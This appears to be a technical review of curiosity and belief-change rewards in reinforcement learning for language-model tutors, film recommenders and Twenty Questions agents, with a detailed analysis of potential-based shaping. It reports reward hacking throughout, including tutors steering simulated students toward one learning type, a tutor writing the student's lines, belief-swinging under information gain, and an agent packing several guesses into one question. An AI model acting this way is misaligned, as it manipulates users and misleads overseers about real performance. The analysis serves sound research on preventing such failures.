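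In the exercise task, the same two entropy rewards did no such damage, and both raised the adviser's success rate well above the baseline's. This is most likely because the main reward in that task depended on getting the user's type right. An adviser that led the user model to conclude that everyone should take up swimming would have earned the certainty reward but lost the main reward with most users. Facts about the user were also harder to distort. A simulated student who asked for a story can easily become enthusiastic about a model plant, but a user whose backstory includes a knee injury has less reason to agree that the knee is fine. So an ungrounded reward can work if another part of the training penalizes certainty about the wrong type, which was not the case in the tutoring task.

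Taking the difference in entropy didn't help with any of this, because the single rise in certainty that earns the reward can still be towards the wrong user type.

### When every change of belief pays

The tutor trained with the information-gain reward did even worse, winning 7% of the comparisons on personalization and 1% of those on quality. Unlike the entropy tutors, which suited one group of students, it suited almost none.

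One honest discovery, from even odds to 0.9, earns 0.37. But any change of belief earns points, and a swing from 0.9 for stories to 0.9 for hands-on work earns

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76$$

and so does the swing back. In a ten-turn lesson, a tutor that identified the student's type at the first turn and then taught would earn 0.37 in total. A tutor that reversed the belief at each of the remaining nine turns would earn about 16.2. At the weight of 9 that Wan and colleagues used, the totals are 3.3 points and 146 points before discounting.

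Statisticians use information gain to choose which experiment to run next, and the same trick fails there because an ideal observer who is 90% sure of something will rarely find strong evidence against it. The observer's next belief must on average equal the present one, since otherwise the observer should already have changed it. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 can therefore happen at most one time in nine. With two types, the expected information gain over a whole conversation can never exceed the uncertainty at the start, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so an ideal observer of a student whose type stays fixed could not average several points per lesson. A developer could monitor this limit during training. If the average total rises above 0.69, the user model is updating its beliefs incorrectly, and the tutor is being rewarded for those errors.

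The two win rates are about what one would expect if the tutor had learned to swing the belief back and forth, since a lesson that keeps changing the student's apparent taste can hardly suit that taste or explain much about photosynthesis. But they don't prove that the tutor learned to do this.

### Who changed: the classifier, the simulated student or a person?

Wan and colleagues call the entropy tutors' conduct "controlling behavior". On their project page, they describe a policy that "attempts to convince the classifier that the user belongs to one particular type", where the classifier is the user model. A few lines earlier, they write of convincing the user model to adopt preferences that are easier to cater to, but the user model has no preferences and only estimates the student's. The two descriptions confuse misreading the student with changing the student.

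The transcripts contain examples of both. In one, a student says that stories work best, and the tutor replies that it too likes hands-on learning. The student then agrees. The tutor's reply assumes that the student already prefers hands-on work, so a student who wanted to stick with stories would have to contradict the tutor.

In another transcript, the trained model writes the student's lines as well as its own, so it doesn't need to persuade the student of anything. The user model processes the conversation as a single text, and if it attributes an invented line of enthusiasm to the student, its estimate of the student shifts to match. The developer can fix this measurement error by cutting off the tutor's message where it starts to speak for the student, or by basing the estimate only on the student's real replies. Neither fix would help with the student who agreed, because that student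 really did say those words.

When the simulated student agreed, its prompt still described someone who learns best through stories. Two co-authors of the curiosity study, Abdulhai and Jaques, returned to this problem later that year in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that earlier work on training teacher models had found the student "easily convinced" to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. It then measures how well small open models keep to an assigned role when no teacher is being trained to push them out of it. A larger language model checked each of the student's lines against the student's description. Only 51% of the lines fitted for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is similar in size to the student in the curiosity study, compared with 82% for Llama 8B and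 73% for Mistral 7B.

The Gemma student was much better at agreeing with itself. By the same judge's assessment, 93% of its lines were consistent with everything it had said before. A student could get this pair of scores by slipping into a different role early on and then staying in it. (The conversations ran from 10 to 60 turns and the students had 27 possible learning styles, so the 51% doesn't carry over directly to ten-turn lessons with two styles.)

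This weakens the case for calling the tutor persuasive. If a student model loses track of its own preference about half the time with an ordinary teacher, a tutor rewarded for certainty only has to find the direction in which the student drifts most easily. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) makes the general point that when a simulated student's behaviour shifts partway through a session, the shift may come from the model's instability and have little to do with the teaching. One way to separate the two would be to have the entropy tutor and an untrained tutor teach the same students, and compare how often story-lovers end up asking for activities. Any additional switches with the entropy tutor would be attributable to that tutor.

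The experiment shows that reinforcement learning finds and exploits ways to influence the user's replies when doing so raises a certainty reward. It provides no evidence of how well this would work on people, since no people took part and the student model had only 2 billion parameters.

Developers can at least make the simulated student harder to sway. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a Llama 8B student for lines that fitted its description, which made it 20.6% more consistent than the untrained model in the teaching task. They acknowledge that people do change their minds for good reasons, and that this training may penalize a simulated user for doing so. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) starts from the same Education Dialogue data but gives each simulated student a hidden preference for direct instruction or interactive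 guidance, and a way of reacting to teaching that doesn't suit it: frustrated, rude, anxious or disengaged. A student who gets annoyed at a third model plant gives the user model much better evidence of that preference than one who cheers. Before settling on the student's prompt, the researchers had human raters check, in 50 tutoring situations, whether the reactions fitted the assigned preference.

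### What grounding repairs

According to the project page, accuracy-based rewards "can resolve these issues". The arithmetic supports this for the problem of steering students away from their true type. A tutor that pushes every student toward the same type will lose points with about half of them, so it can earn the reward reliably only by finding out each student's type.

Later work on question-asking agents uses the same idea. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask a clarifying question before it answers an ambiguous request. The added reward for a question is

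$$\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with the user's reply}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without it})$$

where $y^*$ is the true answer and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. This is the log-accuracy difference again, with the correct answer in place of the user's type. A question that makes the reference model confident of a wrong answer loses points. Freezing the reference model means that the reward doesn't shift as the policy changes, although a policy can still learn the weak spots of a frozen model, as the entropy tutors did.

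Grounding does not prevent other forms of reward hacking. A tutor is still rewarded for steering a student further towards their true type, so if it learns that a student mildly likes stories, it gains by drawing out more and more enthusiasm for them, as the Accuracy tutor did with its endless stories. Once the tutor knows the type, it could also write a few enthusiastic lines on the student's behalf and be rewarded for them.

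A policy may even be able to choose a target that is trivially easy to predict. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies models that answer a question and state their confidence, with a reward that checks the confidence against whether the answer was correct. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between confidence and correctness. A model that gets a question right half of the time and honestly states 50% confidence is penalized 0.25 on average. If it answers "Unknown" with zero confidence, it receives no penalty, because the answer is certain to be wrong. Whether this increases the total reward depends on how much reward the model would have received for a correct answer. In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes gave up in this way by the end of training. The reward was always based on whether the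 answer was correct, but it did not require the model to attempt the question.

Simulated users come with labels, but labels for real users have to be collected. A developer could ask a sample of real users about their preferences before the lesson starts, hide the answers from the tutor, and use them only to compute the reward. Students asked after ten turns with a steering tutor may instead report the preference the tutor steered them toward.

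### Losing track of the user, or losing variety

People who train language models also use "collapse" to describe a model whose outputs become short, repetitive or nearly identical. This loss of variety makes the model's next message predictable from the conversation so far, so the entropy $H(\text{message} \mid \text{conversation})$ is low. Collapse onto one user type means that the kind of lesson no longer depends on the student, so the mutual information $I(\text{lesson style};\, u)$ is close to zero. Either can occur without the other. A tutor that gives every student hands-on activities has collapsed onto one type, even if it has a thousand different activities. A tutor can also avoid collapsing onto one type with very little variety, by using two fixed scripts, one for each type of student.

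Researchers training models to reason now often reward a model for its own certainty, without checking its answers against correct ones. Their results mostly concern the variety of the model's responses. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tracked several such rewards over 100 training steps. The models' responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while a comparison model trained with the standard algorithm, GRPO, stayed at about 5,300. Shorter responses scored as more certain regardless of the problem's difficulty. The entropy of the responses fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, and the models repeated themselves at least 17 times as often as at the start. These experiments involved no user, so this can't be the same failure as the tutor's.

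The cause is closer than the symptoms. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a reward that pays a model for giving the answer that it gives most often itself. If that majority answer currently has probability $p$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best response to the reward is to raise the probability to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

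With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, though actual training moves only part of the way at each update. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. He et al. call this effect sharpening, because the model becomes more likely to give the answers it already tended to give.

Their experiments support this. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong, and in the other three its answer changed. On a large set of problems, the majority reward at first worked as well as training on the correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adjusting the training settings changed when this happened but almost never prevented it. Some reward formulas damaged the answers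 by making them very short, and others by padding them with repeated tokens.

The entropy tutors fit this account if "hands-on lesson" takes the place of the majority answer. A slight lean at the start becomes a rule by the end, and the reward has no means of discovering that the lean was wrong for half of the students. He and colleagues also found that training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, whereas 512 or more led to reward hacking. They suggest that a model can learn a handful of problems one by one, while a large set pushes it towards a change in its general behaviour. The tutor's shortcut is of the general kind, since the same hands-on opening works for any topic and any student. (This comparison is suggestive only, because nobody has varied the number of students or topics in the tutoring task to test it.)

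*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, gives two conditions under which minimizing entropy helps. The model must already assign a useful share of its probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. Tutoring complicates the second condition. The correct answer to a math problem doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but in a conversation the evidence comes from a student who is responding to the tutor, so the tutor can elicit replies that justify its confidence.

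It also makes the usual remedy, a reward based on checking, harder to apply. He and colleagues had more success with such a reward on a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, and a model that verified its own attempts kept improving, although the policy tried to exploit the verifier around step 200 before recovering. A student's taste is harder to verify. The obvious way is to ask the student, but the earlier conversation with the tutor may have influenced the answer.

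### A film recommender that improved without labels

The strongest evidence in favour of ungrounded rewards comes from Amazon. In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to recommend films and rewarded it for reducing its own uncertainty about what to recommend, regardless of which film the user would choose. To measure the uncertainty after an exchange, they had the model write five lists of five films and computed the entropy of the titles, giving more weight to those near the top. Without the weighting, 25 different titles would give 4.64 bits, and the same five films in every list would give 2.32. The reward for a message is the drop in entropy from before the message to either after the user's reply or the end of the conversation.

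Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, guided by real conversations about films from two datasets, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model made the recommendations. On the larger dataset, ReDial, the untrained model reached the right film in 25.4% of simulated conversations. Training on the drop in entropy up to the end of the conversation, without using the right film, raised this to 32.8%, compared with 30.0% for a rival reward that used both the right film and a language model's rating of how interactive the chatbot was. The average number of turns needed to reach the film fell from 2.94 to 2.74. On the smaller dataset, INSPIRED, the best entropy-trained version scored 27.9% and the same rival scored 26.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

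These are real improvements, because the right film was fixed in advance and steering can't easily inflate the measure. A recommender that talked every user into the same comedy would usually get the film wrong. Why didn't the recommender fail as the tutor did?

The training method probably matters most. Bai and colleagues generated the conversations beforehand, scored pairs of alternative messages, and trained the model to prefer the one that reduced entropy more. Because the model learned from a fixed collection of messages written by an ordinary chatbot, it could not happen to write a manipulative message, be rewarded for it, and produce more like it over thousands of rounds, as the tutor could. The simulated user was also a far more capable model with a detailed conversation to follow, so its preferences may have been harder to change.

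The averages could still hide some collapse. A recommender that leaned towards popular films would do better with users of mainstream taste and worse with the rest, and Bai and colleagues don't break the results down by kind of user. They also note that naming a few films and asking for an opinion can reduce uncertainty as well as a general question about taste does. This may be good practice, since people often find it easier to react to a suggestion than to describe what they like. But the tutor took the same approach with its hands-on activities, and entropy drops by the same amount whether the suggestion uncovered a preference or created one. An online algorithm would let the recommender explore that difference, and Bai and colleagues list training with two of them, PPO and GRPO, as future work.

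## Paying only for change: what potential-based shaping guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Wan and colleagues class the entropy-difference reward, along with the accuracy difference and the log-accuracy difference, as potential-based shaping, a way of adding a reward that provably doesn't change which policy is best. The tutor they trained with the entropy difference still pushed every student towards hands-on activities. The proof is sound, but it covers only tasks that never end or that always end in the same state, and lessons end in different states.

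### Why the payments cancel

A program can exploit a reward for progress if it isn't penalized for losing that progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because part of every lap went towards the goal.

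The cure is to charge as much for moving away as moving closer earned. The developer gives every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, which works like height on a hillside. A move from $s$ to the next state $s'$ then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the developer picks. They also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy come out best, unless the developer knows something more about the environment. (*Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, traces a similar result back to Porteus in 1975.)

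In the tutoring task, the state is the conversation so far, and the potential is a score for the user model's belief $b$, such as the probability it gives to the true type. Over a lesson of $T$ turns, the discounted payments add up as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t)\big)
&= \big(\gamma\phi(b_1)-\phi(b_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\phi(b_2)-\gamma\phi(b_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^T\phi(b_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\phi(b_{T-1})\big)\\
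&= \gamma^T\phi(b_T)-\phi(b_0)
\end{aligned}$$

Every belief between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign as the result of one turn and once with a minus sign as the start of the next, so it cancels. The total is the last belief minus the first.

Without discounting, a potential-based bonus must sum to zero over any round trip. If the tutor leads the user model from 0.9 for stories to 0.9 for hands-on work and back again, the accuracy difference subtracts 0.8 on the way out and adds 0.8 on the way back. Information gain adds 1.76 each way, for a total of 3.52, so no choice of potential could produce it.

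The first belief $b_0$ is fixed before the tutor writes anything, so $-\phi(b_0)$ doesn't affect how policies rank. The same reasoning works from the middle of a lesson. Shaping lowers the expected total of every possible next message by the potential of the current state, so the messages keep their order. As Klassen notes, this shift is the same for every policy, good or bad, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

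Ng and colleagues assumed that the learner can see the state, but a tutor can't see the student's type. Problems with hidden facts are usually modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), Eck, Soh and colleagues proposed that the potential for such problems should score the belief about the hidden fact. One of the potentials they suggested was certainty. They tested the approach in a small game where a robot inspects rocks of unknown quality, earns 10 points for sampling a good one, loses 10 for a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead tends to take the sure 10 points for leaving. A potential that favoured checking all the rocks first greatly raised its score.

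Wan and colleagues take their theorem from this work. As they state it, the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the belief. The two accuracy-based potentials also depend on the student's true type, so of the three difference rewards, only the entropy difference, the one that failed, meets this requirement. The cancellation still works for the other two because the student's type stays fixed during a lesson.

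### The last belief still earns a bonus

The other surviving term is $\gamma^T\phi(b_T)$, and the tutor can strongly influence the last belief, $b_T$. If the task never ends, $\gamma^T$ goes to zero and so does the term. If every attempt ends in the same state, the last potential is the same for all of them. But a lesson can end after ten turns with almost any belief in the user model, and at $\gamma = 0.95$ the last potential is still weighted at 60%. It takes 90 turns for that weight to fall below 1%.

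Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which shaping makes the learner prefer the wrong choice. The learner starts from a state with zero potential and chooses between two exits. The first has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shaped reward is 950 for the first exit and 109.5 for the second. Grześ also points out that the longer version of Eck and colleagues' work proves its guarantee only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

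The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, even when it stops only because it reached a step limit. The last turn then receives a bonus of $-\phi(b_{T-1})$, which cancels the potential the tutor has built up, so the bonuses in every lesson total $-\phi(b_0)$. Leaving out the last bonus doesn't work, because the total then depends on $b_{T-1}$, the belief one turn earlier. Grześ proposed that shortcut in earlier work and withdraws it here.

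The formulas that Wan and colleagues print make no exception for the last turn. That matters for the entropy difference, whose potential is $-H(b)$. Take the two tutors from before: the one that asks ends with a belief of 0.9 for the right type, and the one that steers ends with 0.98 for the wrong type. After five turns their totals are

$$\text{asks: } 0.693 - 0.774\times 0.325 \approx 0.44 \qquad\qquad \text{steers: } 0.693 - 0.774\times 0.098 \approx 0.62$$

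The whole advantage of steering comes from the last belief. If the final potential were zero, both tutors would get 0.693, and the added reward over a whole lesson would not favor making the user model certain. This is an inference from the formulas. Wan and colleagues don't discuss the final potential, and they attribute the failure to the missing label. The two explanations are compatible, because the entropy difference leaves a bonus for certainty at the end of the lesson, and without the label that bonus is just as large when the belief is wrong.

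The difference form did help lesson quality. The judge preferred the entropy-difference tutor's lessons to the plain Entropy tutor's in 73% of quality comparisons, as one would expect if the tutor no longer earned a new bonus for certainty at every turn.

For the accuracy-based rewards, the leftover term may well have done most of the good. It amounts to a bonus for ending the lesson with a transcript from which a reader can tell the student's true type. Had the payments cancelled completely, the best policy would still have been whatever the main reward favoured, and the main reward ignores the student's type. Yet Wan and colleagues hoped that the curiosity reward would make lessons more personal anyway, and it did. An added reward can't be expected to do this and also leave the best policy alone. (The conflict is a little softer in practice, since the reward model may give some credit for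 responding to a preference that the student has mentioned.)

So a developer has to decide what the added reward is for. If it is only meant to speed up learning, the final potential should be zero. If personalization is a goal that the main reward leaves out, the developer wants the best policy to change, and the theorem doesn't help determine whether the change is an improvement.

### Five turns or ten

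The leftover term also affects which lesson length earns the tutor the most reward. In the table, $\gamma = 0.95$ and the probability of the true type is assumed to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and stay there.

| Added reward | Last potential | Total over 5 turns | Total over 10 turns | Total with a final potential of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Log-accuracy difference | −0.11 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
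| Entropy difference | −0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The accuracy difference mildly penalizes longer conversations, while the other two slightly reward them, depending on the sign of the potential. A probability is positive, so discounting it over more turns lowers the reward. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so discounting moves it closer to zero and raises the reward. A turn that leaves the belief unchanged earns $-0.05\,\phi(b)$, which is −0.045 for the accuracy difference and about +0.005 for the log-accuracy difference.

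With the weight of 9, extending a lesson from five turns to ten lowers the tutor's reward by 1.4 points under the accuracy difference, which gives it some reason to end lessons early. Under the log-accuracy difference, the tutor gains 0.17 points, but the five-turn delay would reduce a main reward of more than about 0.9 points by more than that. The plain Accuracy reward added 12.6 points for the same five turns, so the difference form removes nearly all of the incentive to stall, though a little remains under the log-accuracy version.

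Whether the shaping reward favors shorter or longer lessons is nearly arbitrary, because it can depend on how the developer writes the potential. Suppose the developer measures the shortfall from certainty and uses $b(u^*) - 1$ as the potential. The tutor's knowledge is the same as before, but the totals become 0.42 over five turns and 0.44 over ten, so the longer lesson now earns slightly more instead of less. With a final potential of zero, the constant would still change the total, but by the same amount for every lesson.

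These totals depend on the first belief, the last belief and the number of turns, so the tutor gets the same reward whether it asks what the student likes in the first message or the ninth, provided the last belief is the same. The plain Accuracy reward favoured asking early. Under shaping, that incentive has to come from the main reward, which should be higher if the tutor has time to use the answer.

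### What a perfect cancellation would leave unsolved

If a developer does set the final potential to zero, the theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which policy is best for the main reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the reward model overrates role-playing videos so much that the best policy is a tutor that offers them to everyone, that policy is still the best after shaping. If shaping speeds up learning, the tutor may reach that policy sooner.

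The theorem also doesn't predict what policy a developer will have after 30,000 training steps. In a 2003 note, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates were raised or lowered by the potential. Shaping in effect changes where learning starts, and a bad starting point slows learning. The proof concerns algorithms that learn a value for each action, whereas Wan and colleagues adjust the policy directly, with a value model to help. *Reward Shaping* shows that the added rewards don't change the difference in value between two actions in the same state, and this does apply to their method. The added reward would therefore be useless with a value model that already predicted everything correctly, and it can help only while those predictions are poor.

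That is also when it can mislead, because the tutor gains points for a steering message at once and loses them only when the lesson ends. In the algorithm that Wan and colleagues used, a deduction nine turns later reaches the first message directly at only 40% of its size, although discounting alone would leave 63%. The value model has to make up the difference, which it can do only after it has learned to predict the deduction. In the meantime, the tutor could learn to steer, and it might not unlearn this before training stopped.

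There is little evidence on how much shaping helps large learning systems. Most of the favourable results come from grid worlds and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary added rewards, but were much less sensitive to how they were weighted. That would have been useful in the tutoring task, where one weight had to work for added rewards of very different sizes.

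The theorem also requires that the potential depend only on the state. The tutor's belief qualifies because the user model is fixed and takes only the transcript as input. If the developer retrained the user model during training, the same transcript could have different potentials at different times. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential may vary over time, provided the number subtracted at the start of each turn matches the number added at the end of the previous one. Potentials that also depend on the chosen message need a further correction when the learner picks its actions.

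### Turning any curiosity bonus into one that cancels

Most published curiosity bonuses are not differences of a potential. Many depend on the whole history of training, because they reward an agent for situations it has rarely met or that a second network predicts badly. In the well-known "noisy TV" problem, an agent rewarded for surprise stops in front of a screen of random images and never moves on.

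The usual response is to lower the weight of the bonus until the bad behaviour disappears. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two efforts to do better. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues proved that it protects only the first action of an attempt. Their replacement gradually reduces the bonus's weight to zero during training, which protects the best policy but gives up the bonus for part of the training.

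Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simpler way. The agent collects its bonus as usual until the last step, which takes it all back. If $F_n$ is the bonus at step $n$ of an attempt with $N$ steps, the last step earns

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

in place of its own bonus. The powers of $\gamma$ work like interest, so that the late charge exactly offsets the early payments after discounting.

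If potential-based shaping were applied to the plain Accuracy reward at 0.4 per turn, a tutor would gain 3.6 over the first nine turns of a ten-turn lesson and then lose 4.69. In a five-turn lesson, it would gain 1.6 and then lose 1.82. Both totals are zero after discounting, so the tutor would have no incentive to stall. But at a weight of 9, the ten-turn tutor would lose 42 points just as the main reward arrives, which could easily obscure a difference of a point or two in the quality of the lesson.

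Forbes and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. An agent that always receives a large deduction at the end of an attempt may learn to avoid the places where attempts end, including the goal. Their second version first subtracts the bonus's running average from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the final deduction both average zero. They tested both versions on a small maze in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal within 640 steps. In the hardest setting, the agent trained with the averaged version learned the task in 1.26 million steps and then needed 51 steps per attempt. With the unconverted bonus, the agent took 6.07 million steps to learn the task and then needed 62 per attempt. Agents trained with the version without averaging, or with no bonus, never learned it.

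In the easiest setting, the agent with the unconverted bonus learned fastest and the agent with no bonus ended up with the shortest routes, so converting the bonus does not always improve results. A second test used a grid with a cliff along one edge, where curiosity is more of a distraction than a help. The agent with the unconverted bonus never reached the goal. The agent with the averaged conversion did as well as the one with no bonus, while the version without averaging failed here too. On a much longer cliff, none of the agents found a stable route.

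The conversion requires only that the bonus at a step not depend on what the agent does later. The Accuracy reward and information gain meet this condition because both depend only on the conversation so far. Empowerment, a bonus for keeping many future options open, does not meet it. One of the rewards that Bai and colleagues used for their film recommender also fails, because it measures the drop in entropy from before a message to the end of the conversation, which every later message affects. In the follow-up paper, Forbes and colleagues generalize the method to a family of conversions and prove that the family includes every potential-based reward that keeps the guarantee. In their tests, agents learned better with some of these conversions than with the original.

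Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat learning about an unknown environment as a decision problem in its own right, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The state in this problem includes everything the agent has experienced since training began, so a potential can score what the agent has found out as well as where it is.

They prove that any potential over the history is safe in meta-learning, where training produces a learner that must find its way in each new environment. For ordinary reinforcement learning, their guarantee also requires that the potential be bounded and never fall. One example is the number of different places an agent has ever visited. This number can only rise, and it stops rising once the agent has been everywhere, so late in training the agent has nothing left to exploit.

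A tutor's belief about its student doesn't meet the second condition, because it resets to even odds with every new student. Meta-learning is a closer match, because each student can be treated as a new environment and the lesson as the time for learning about it. But lessons end, so the final potential would need the same care as before. Lidayan and colleagues tested their method on slot machines with unknown odds and on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill.

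Neither group trained a language model. Wan and colleagues call their study the first to use shaping to train one, and it compares several potentials but reports no test of a final potential of zero. That test would require changing only the last reward of each lesson. If the leftover bonus causes the steering, this change should remove most of the entropy-difference tutor's preference for hands-on work. It should also remove much of the accuracy-difference tutor's advantage over the baseline in personalization.

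## Belief-change rewards in question-asking agents: clipping, caps and turn costs

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent when its belief rises and subtracts the same amount if its belief falls back. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward but drops the penalty. Its method, ΔBelief-RL, trains small language models to play Twenty Questions, in which the agent has 20 yes/no questions to find a secret word. In theory, the agent could get more reward by letting its belief fall and recover, but its games got shorter and it won more of them.

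### Paying for rises and ignoring falls

The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered their questions. After each answer, the method measures $b_t$, the probability that the agent itself gives to the secret word when completing the phrase "Is the secret". The reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\ 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

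The first term is the result of the game, worth 2 points for a win and copied to every turn. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. The penalties are 0.05 for using turns, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one.

Without the "max", the middle term would be the log-accuracy difference from the curiosity-reward study, with the secret word in place of the user's type. Suppose the belief goes from 0.2 to 0.4, back to 0.2, and up to 0.4 again. Each rise earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ before weighting and the fall costs nothing, so the total is 1.39, although the net gain is only 0.69. In general, with $\Delta_t$ for the change in log-probability at turn $t$,

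$$\sum_t \max(\Delta_t, 0) = (\log b_T - \log b_0) + \sum_t \max(-\Delta_t, 0)$$

The clipped total therefore exceeds the net gain by exactly the amount that the belief fell along the way.

Clipping rises and falls at the same limit doesn't restore the cancellation. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward household and web-shopping agents for progress, and in most of their runs they clip each reward to between -0.3 and 0.3. A mistake that wipes out 0.6 of the progress then brings a penalty of only 0.3, while repairing it in two steps of 0.3 each brings a total reward of 0.6. They acknowledge that the rewards cancel only without clipping, and they don't claim the shaping guarantee for the clipped version.

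In Twenty Questions, an ideal player would never trigger the clipping. If the answers are always truthful, the secret word is always consistent with them, so Bayes' rule gives

$$b_t = \frac{b_{t-1}}{P(\text{answer}_t)}$$

and the belief in the right word can rise or stay put but can't fall. A fall means that the agent misread an answer or that the answer was wrong. Clipping therefore removes mostly measurement error here. In a tutoring session it would remove more than that, because a student who prefers stories may still cheer for a model plant, and an ideal observer would then lower the probability of stories.

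The measurement errors are large. Auzina and colleagues report single-turn changes in log-probability from about −22 to 24, but a player who started with 10,000 equally likely nouns could gain only $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ over a whole game. At a weight of 0.1, recovering from a fall of 22 would earn 2.2 points, more than a win adds to any one turn, so an agent could have exploited these errors to increase its reward.

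### More wins in fewer questions

The table shows the share of games the agents won with words they had not seen in training. StarPO is ordinary outcome training, which rewards the game as a whole and also penalizes turns.

| Agent | Before reinforcement learning | StarPO | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

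(The larger ΔBelief agent's figure is 35.65% in the paper's other tables, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.) DeepSeek-V3.2, a model more than a hundred times as large, won 14.4% of its games without special training.

During training, the ΔBelief agents also cut the number of questions and the share of repeated questions faster than the StarPO agents did. Part of the drop in the number of questions comes from winning, since a correct guess ends the game.

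Training worked with a belief-reward weight of 0.05, worked best at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or more. The collapse isn't surprising, because at 0.5 the largest jump in belief would earn 12 points, compared with 2 for winning.

Auzina and colleagues also compared five ways of treating the belief change. The two that rewarded only rises did best. The unclipped version has a theoretical guarantee that they lack, but it learned noticeably worse because large negative values outweighed the result of the game. Its worse performance makes sense if most of the falls were errors.

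When other models answered its questions, the larger agent still won 31.2% of games with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 37.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so it had not just adapted to one simulated user.

### Several guesses in one question

The appendix describes one way the agent exploited the rules. The model that answers the questions also judges the game and ends it as soon as a question mentions the secret word. The agent learned to name a category and list its best-known members in the same question, for example a vegetable "such as, carrot, onion or potato". The agent wins at once if the secret word is on the list, and otherwise still learns whether the category is right.

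In a printed game with the secret word "honeycrisp", the larger agent listed six fruits in one question. It won by asking whether the fruit was "a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple". Earlier, it had learned that the fruit was an apple, pear or orange, but still asked about bananas, grapes and pineapples. So its questions were not always informative, and some of its success came from fitting more guesses into each turn.

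Auzina and colleagues call this the optimal policy for their environment. It exploits the main reward, and a per-turn penalty makes it more attractive, since a turn with six guesses incurs the same penalty as a turn with one. The tests with other simulated users can't detect the problem if the new judges apply the same rule.

A game in which the agent had to identify a city provides better evidence, because automatic checks rejected wins that came from bundling several questions or proposing several cities at once. The larger ΔBelief agent still beat the StarPO agent by 12.6 percentage points, and the smaller one by 3.6. Listing guesses therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage, though it may have inflated the scores in Twenty Questions.

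### Why the games didn't get longer

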